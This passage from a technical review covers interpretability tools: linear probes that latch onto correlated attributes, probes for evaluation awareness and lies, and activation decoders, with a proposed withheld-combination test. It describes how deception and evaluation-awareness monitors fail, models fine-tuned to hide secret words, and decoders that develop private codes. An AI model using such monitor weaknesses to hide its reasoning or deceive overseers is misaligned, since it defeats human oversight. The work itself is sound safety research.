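A value of zero means that changing the attribute has no net effect on the score, and a value of one means that it moves the score as far as changing the label would. For the score T + aN, the value is a. Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits, and a language model made the others. Each edit was used only if it passed two further language-model judgements.

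The table shows the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Label and attribute | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative review, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative review, first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

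The best probe in each setting had an AUROC of at least 0.966. But for some of the most accurate "service" probes, rewriting only the comments about food moved the score most of the way to the opposite verdict on the service. AUROC did not reliably predict a probe's sensitivity to these rewrites, with rank correlations from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

#### What decorrelated training changes

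The correlation in the probe's own training set was enough to make the probe rely on first-person words, which are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. Negation is twice as common in negative reviews, so it should affect probes more if they picked up associations that the language model already had. But under the same 90% correlation in training, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

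The effect mostly disappeared when all four groups were equally common, which removed that correlation. The most accurate probes then had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first person, though sensitivity to food still reached 0.28 with Qwen. Single edits could change a score considerably even where the average shift was small.

The remaining effect of food has a geometric cause that the derivation above can describe. A difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data has the direction d_B, and switching A on changes its score by d_A · d_B. Its sensitivity is therefore

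d_A · d_B / |d_B|²

A difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data for one feature is insensitive to the other only if the two features' directions are at right angles. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and Klein found that this geometry predicted the probes' sensitivity with an average error of 0.11. Food doesn't predict service in balanced data, but a difference-of-means probe for service still responds to food if the model represents both as something like general approval. Logistic regression can partly compensate by tilting its weights away from the food direction.

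#### Choosing a probe by its mismatched groups

Klein's most practical result comes from comparing two ways to select a probe. Researchers usually keep the probe with the highest AUROC on development data. The alternative is to keep the one that ranks best within the two mismatched groups, which requires attribute labels for the development data but no edited texts. Klein then added probes to the comparison that first delete the attribute's average effect from the activations. Each cell gives the selected probe's sensitivity for Qwen and then Gemma.

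| Label and attribute | Best overall AUROC | Best on mismatched groups | The same, with deletion available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Negative review, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Negative review, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 among standard probes and 0.007 with deletion available. These losses are small, but selection alone left most of the food effect in place.

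Selection lowered AUROC more for a fifth pair, toxic comments and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people, by up to 0.018, and by up to 0.036 with deletion. Klein reports this pair only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits. But the ranking on mismatched groups doesn't depend on edits, and it was below 0.5 for all the most accurate probes. They tended to rate harmless comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that don't.

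A high score on the mismatched groups does not prove that a probe is good, because the attribute there is always the opposite of the label. A probe that used only the attribute, with its direction reversed, would rank the examples perfectly. When two language models reread a sample of accepted negation edits, they judged 12% to 22% of them faulty, often because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength. Each test also covers only one attribute, which someone must first identify.

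### Probes for evaluation and for lies

Safety researchers use probes to test whether a language model detects that it is being evaluated. The training data usually consist of benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. Benchmarks also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options, so a prompt's purpose is correlated with its format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built the two missing groups to test probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The first group contains chat requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and the second contains conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table shows the share of prompts that a probe labelled "evaluation".

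| Prompt | Trained on the two usual groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question (evaluation) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompt (evaluation) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat request (ordinary use) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat request in benchmark format (ordinary use) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe almost always classified prompts by their format. The second seemed to avoid this problem entirely, but it could have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because its training and test prompts came from the same four sources. Devbunova also ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models. Both probes labelled all of these prompts as ordinary use, although they are evaluation prompts by any ordinary definition. Training on four groups stopped the probe from relying on format but did not make it a general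 detector of evaluations.

Lie detectors have had similar trouble. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions in the training data accounts for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes work. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attributes that cause such failures in eight earlier probes. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's output in its default role as an assistant, even if the model is role-playing a conspiracy theorist at the time.

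Their first test compared true answers from the assistant with false ones from 15 such characters. Only the false answers came with a character instruction, so the instruction alone reveals which answers are false. In the second test, both answers followed the same character instruction. Three more tests each set truth against one other attribute: whether the answer is likely, matches what a character privately believes, or obeys a formatting instruction. In the formatting test, the model was told to answer in square brackets, and only the false answer did so. The results are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

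| Probe's training data | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
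| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that the four earlier probes rank obedient false answers as more truthful than disobedient true ones, although all five probes appear to work from the first column alone. This makes sense because a model that has learned to be honest breaks a rule when it lies, so dishonesty and disobedience tend to occur together when people collect lies for training.

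The bottom row shows the team's own probe. Its training data includes extra examples in which the model is told to give the wrong answer, with both the obedient false reply and the disobedient true one. This breaks the link between truth and obedience, and between truth and likelihood. The perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising because the team designed the training data with them in mind. The score of 0.98 with the same character instruction is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

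The three named attributes do not explain every failure. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" had near-perfect scores in all three attribute tests, yet its AUROC was only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction. As von Klinski and colleagues conclude, another, unidentified attribute is probably causing this failure.

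## Testing decoders that describe activations in words

A linear probe scores one concept, so each new concept needs a new probe. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words, so that one decoder can take any written question. These decoders can draw on what they learned in training, including which properties usually occur together, so they can produce a plausible answer even when the activations contain nothing relevant.

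### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe a decoder from the research organisation Transluce that has an intermediate step people can inspect. Its subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. For each token (a word or part of a word), an encoder takes the 4,096 activations a at layer 15 and computes

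a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

The inner part, W₁a + b, gives a strength for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the 4,096 numbers in place of words, followed by a written question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on concepts useful for many questions.

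In the first of two training stages, the encoder and decoder learn together from 72 million tokens of unlabeled web text. The researchers cut each passage into three parts of 16 tokens. The subject model processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle part, and the decoder predicts the last part.

In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about a user. In one example, a system message says the user is a woman, and the user asks about brain fog. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's message and has to choose the assumed gender from a list.

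An automated procedure wrote a short description of every concept, so a person can check the decoder's input. When the subject model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder named legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. This gives some support to the decoder's answer, though the description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence would be stronger if the concept were rarely active on harmless requests.

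The concepts can also show how a decoder might use a correlated property to reach a correct answer. For one male user, the concepts that Huang and colleagues list as relevant describe the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder could get this user's gender right by associating those names with men.

### Three related decoders

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the older design, *LatentQA*, in 2024. Its decoder receives the subject model's activations directly, without an encoder, and learns from questions and answers about them. When Huang and colleagues gave a LatentQA decoder the same training data, the two designs had similar accuracy on questions about users, as long as the Predictive Concept Decoder had trained on at least 36 million tokens.

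An *activation oracle* is a LatentQA decoder with broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about the subject model's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and tasks where the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the activations. The oracles are often wrong, and they answer without expressing uncertainty because their training doesn't teach them to express it.

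*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) need no questions. In the design that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbaliser writes a description of an activation and a reconstructor tries to regenerate the activation from the description alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction h′ close to the original h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

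FVE = 1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the mean activation scores 0. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs built on three Claude models. They note that the score does not require the text to be readable or true. The descriptions stay in fluent English because training starts from summaries that Claude wrote and penalises the verbaliser for moving far from that style.

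### What existing tests hold out

Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on questions about 78 user attributes and kept two, gender and age, for testing. This shows whether the decoder can handle a new question, but not whether it can tell two correlated concepts apart. The test users may have the other properties that usually go with their gender or age, so a decoder that inferred gender from occupation could do well.

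Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets held out entirely from training. They also tested them on fine-tuned models, although they had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models. In one test, each subject model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

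Secrets of this kind help to rule out *text inversion*, in which a decoder may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes text inversion as a confound that makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether earlier benchmarks had this problem. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, a LatentQA decoder for a Llama model averaged 64%. The same language model averaged 64% when it received only the text.

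Li and colleagues then made a dataset in which the text did not help the decoder. They invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned subject models on biographies of them. In one version, names and countries matched as they usually do, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan. In another, they shuffled the attributes, and he came from France. The decoder received activations from the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and had to name his country.

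| Subject model learned | Answers scored against | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pairings | usual pairings | 72% |
| Shuffled pairings | shuffled pairings | 3% |
| Shuffled pairings | usual pairings | 94% |

The decoder almost always gave the country that the name suggests and almost never the one the subject model had learned in fine-tuning. But the table doesn't show where the usual pairing came from. The subject model had also learned from ordinary text that such names are common in Pakistan, and if fine-tuning left that association in its activations, the decoder might have read it correctly.

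In another experiment, which is clearer on this point, they trained the decoder's language model, but not the subject model, on invented facts about invented people. The decoder gave the invented facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, although it could not have got them from the subject model. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing might explain 12% but is unlikely to explain 45%.

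### A withheld-combination test for decoders

No published study seems to have removed the mismatched combinations of two concepts from such a decoder's training data and then tested the decoder on them, so the following protocol is a proposal. Its example uses two facts about a user that often go together, being retired and being over 65. Mismatched combinations would include an athlete who retired at 35 and a judge who still works at 70.

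1. **Write dialogues for all four groups.** A system message states the user's age and whether the user works. The user's own message is the same in every group, and the decoder receives activations only from that message, so its wording gives nothing away.
2. **Check the subject model.** Fit a linear probe for each concept on data in which all four groups are equally common.
3. **Withhold the mismatched groups.** Remove retired users under 65 and working users over 65 from the decoder's training data, but keep the questions about both concepts.
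4. **Ask about each concept separately.** For new dialogues from all four groups, ask "Is the user retired?" and, in a separate query, "Is the user over 65?"
5. **Train a balanced reference.** Give the same decoder the same number of examples, drawn equally from the four groups.
6. **Reverse the pairing.** Train another copy on only the two mismatched groups and test it on the other two.

The questions about retirement and age have to be separate because the answer to "Is the user a retired person over 65?" is "no" in both withheld groups. A decoder could answer correctly without identifying which half of the description was false.

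The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with this by asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the options swapped, and averaging the results.

Repeating a query helps to measure how confident a decoder is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers worked best, while asking the oracle for a confidence number gave no useful signal. However, agreement would not reveal the error that this protocol looks for, because a decoder that always infers retirement from age would give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

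#### A worked example with invented numbers

The accuracies below are made up to show how to read a result.

| Group | In training? | "Retired?" | "Retired?", reference | "Over 65?" | "Over 65?", reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired, over 65 | yes | 96% | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| Retired, under 65 | no | 22% | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| Working, over 65 | no | 30% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Working, under 65 | yes | 96% | 92% | 97% | 93% |

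An ordinary test would contain only the two training groups, on which the decoder does better than the reference on both questions. On the withheld groups, the decoder's accuracy on retirement averages 26%, compared with 86% for the reference, while its accuracy on age hardly changes. The decoder is evidently answering both questions mainly from age, and the reference's accuracy shows that the decoder could have learned to read retirement from the same activations.

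Adding the two accuracies within a withheld group shows whether the decoder distinguishes the concepts at all. The correct answers to the two questions differ in these groups. If the decoder gives the same answer to both, exactly one is right. If it gives different answers, either both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

Acc(retired) + Acc(over 65) = 100% + (share with both right) − (share with both wrong)

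For retired users under 65, the decoder's accuracies on the two questions add up to 22 + 88 = 110%, so it must have answered both correctly for at least 10% of them. Retirement affects its answers somewhat, but age usually affects them more.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose the decoder describes a working 70-year-old user as retired. This error could have several causes. The subject model may not represent whether the user works, in which case no decoder could recover it. The subject model may represent it, but the decoder may have learned from its skewed training data to treat signs of age as signs of retirement. Or the decoder may recover the age correctly, and its language model may then output "retired" because most 70-year-olds are.

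| Check | Subject model lacks the concept | Decoder misreads it | Language model guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced probe, tested on the withheld groups | near 50% | well above 50% | well above 50% |
| Errors after training on the reversed pairing | not informative | reverse | stay the same |
| Language model that receives only the age, in words | not informative | may answer differently | makes the same errors |

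A probe score near 50% suggests that the subject model lacks the concept, but doesn't prove it, since the balanced reference may still detect what the probe's weighted sum misses.

Reversing the pairing separates misreading from guessing. A copy of the decoder trained only on young retirees and old workers would learn to treat signs of youth as signs of retirement. Tested on the usual combinations, it would then describe 70-year-old retirees as "working", whereas a decoder guessing from general knowledge would still answer "retired". A real decoder may do both, in which case the size of the change after the reversal indicates how much of its behavior comes from the training data.

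A Predictive Concept Decoder can also lose information in its encoder, which keeps only 16 concepts, and retirement may not be among them. Huang and colleagues tested for this kind of loss in another setting, where the decoder had to detect that a disguised prompt would lead the subject model to give dangerous instructions. When they removed the encoder after training, the detection rate more than tripled for one type of disguise, so the activations contained useful information that the 16 concepts had left out.

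#### Why web text makes withholding difficult

The decoder will still have learned about young retirees even if they are deleted from the question-and-answer data. Its language model was trained on a huge amount of text that includes retired footballers and working grandparents. A Predictive Concept Decoder also trains on activations from web passages, some of which will describe such people. Huang and colleagues mixed web text into half of the second training stage to reduce forgetting.

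As with the pretrained image encoders discussed earlier, this makes success harder to interpret than failure. If the decoder gets the withheld groups wrong and the balanced reference gets them right, the skewed training data caused the errors despite everything else the decoder had learned.

Filtering the web text would help, but a filter would miss passages that only imply a person's age or job. Invented concepts offer better control. Li and colleagues made a version of their dataset with names, countries and foods that don't exist, such as a person called Thexyx Wyryx from Lumina. A tester could pair invented properties at random and withhold some of the pairs, and the language model couldn't rely on knowing which properties usually go together. But the tester would learn little about the natural correlations that matter in practice. Testing with both real and invented concepts would show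 how much the results depend on prior knowledge.

### Oracles that miss a word a probe can find

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a failure that clearly came from the decoder rather than the subject model. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to use one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. Some copies gave helpful hints and others refused to discuss the word. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from the original model or one of the fine-tuned copies.

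An oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf". The results below are for subject models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on data from the word game.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

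The 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same game. Their subject models were fine-tuned from a different model, Gemma-2-9B, on data that was 90% ordinary chat, which probably made the word harder to read.

The failing oracles didn't output the secret word, but linear probes on their own activations identified it far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, so the information still reached them. Undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability again, while undoing it in the early layers did not. When a subject model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

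A plausible explanation is that the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question or answer, so it could never help predict an answer, much as a background that is the same in every picture can't help predict the bird. Training may also have taught the oracle to keep the word out of its output, since the word was hardly ever the right answer.

The probes on the subject models were almost perfect, but examples from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both their training and test data. As Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, the probes may have detected the copy instead of the word. The success of the oracle trained on the original model is better evidence that the activations contained information about the word. The effect was much smaller for subject models that refused to discuss the word, because every oracle did poorly on those. The study also covers only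 one base model and five words.

### Descriptions that reconstruct well but are false

An NLA's reconstruction score applies to a whole description, so it can be high even if many individual claims are false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims by changing one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction got worse:

Δ = r(description) − r(description with one claim changed)

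Here r is 0 when a reconstruction is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, but of the 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the description's general subject.

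A claim can be true and have no effect on the reconstruction, so the 2% doesn't measure how many claims are true. The figure is also probably too low, because in a control the method detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain. Correcting for that detection rate would raise it to about 7%.

Dingeto distinguishes a *storage gap*, in which the activation doesn't contain the fact, from a *readout gap*, in which the activation contains the fact but the description omits or misstates it. These correspond to the first two causes above. The released NLA mostly had a storage gap. After correction for guessing, a probe recovered specific facts from single activations about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the general subject. The verbaliser apparently filled in names and details that the activations didn't contain.

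Dingeto found readout gaps in small artificial datasets in which every fact was known. In one dataset, probes recovered certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. The verbaliser and reconstructor also developed *private codes* in all five standard training runs. For example, the verbaliser might always write "lamp" for a coat, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "lamp" back into the activation for a coat, so the reconstruction would be good even though the description was false.

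The code can be detected with a separately trained reconstructor, which doesn't share it. Changing the coded words affected the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with a separately trained one. True claims still affected the reconstruction with both.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared the usefulness of descriptions with their accuracy. A language model given only the description classified properties of the original text, such as topic and tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy across four released NLAs. Yet the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. One text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

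A claim without support in the text may still be true of the model, because activations can hold inferences that the text never states. But such inferences don't explain the singer's name, and they are unlikely to explain three quarters of all claims. As reconstruction improved during training, unsupported claims and writing faults increased, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 in three models.

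The plausibility of an NLA's descriptions seems to depend more on the descriptions it starts training from than on its FVE. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which one NLA started from implausible descriptions and another from ordinary ones. They reached almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

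Lek and colleagues also have a test that comes close to asking whether a decoder separates paired concepts. It uses texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which share a topic and nearly all their words. The question is who lent the book, and the score compares the probability of the correct answer given the right description with its probability given the description of the other text:

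log [ P(correct answer | own description) / P(correct answer | other description) ]

A description scores zero if it mentions only that someone lent a book. The average score over 12 kinds of task was between 0.6 and 1.1 at the start of training and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 after a few hundred updates. The descriptions therefore contain more than the general topic, though most of their details are unreliable. The researchers didn't withhold any combination of concepts from training, so the test doesn't show what happens when two concepts always occur together in the training data.

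That situation arises when researchers use NLAs to detect whether a model represents a conversation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real ones, edited prompts to make them more realistic, and changed the activations directly. The NLA's mentions of testing rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation pattern for "this prompt looks artificial" would have produced the same results. The probes had this kind of problem because they classified prompts by benchmark format. The mismatched prompts that revealed it could also be used to test the NLA.

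### Descriptions of composed activations

The most encouraging result for new combinations comes from activations that no input produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They computed

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

and gave the result to an NLA to see whether the description mentioned a queen. They did this for 30,176 combinations of words and four subject models.

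With activations taken at the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word ("man" in the example). The verbaliser could have described one of the added words and then moved on to a related word, so the researchers looked at descriptions that mentioned neither "king" nor "woman". Of these, 91% to 95% named the target. They also excluded all analogies in which the activation for "woman" alone ever led to a mention of "queen", and the rate was still 77% to 82%. With activations taken at one later position in the prompt, however, no description mentioned any of the four words.

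This shows that an NLA's description can reflect arithmetic done on an activation, even though the NLA was trained only on activations from real text. It is weaker evidence about withheld combinations, because "queen" is a familiar concept and the sum may be close to the ordinary activation for that word, which the NLA can already describe.

The same arithmetic could produce a harder case. A researcher could take activations for a retired user over 65, subtract those for a working user over 65, and add those for a working user under 65. If the concepts combine additively, the result should represent a retired user under 65. A decoder trained without that group should then answer "yes" to retirement and "no" to being over 65. The researcher would still need to test the decoder on real dialogues from the withheld group, because the subject model may not represent retirees under 65 additively.
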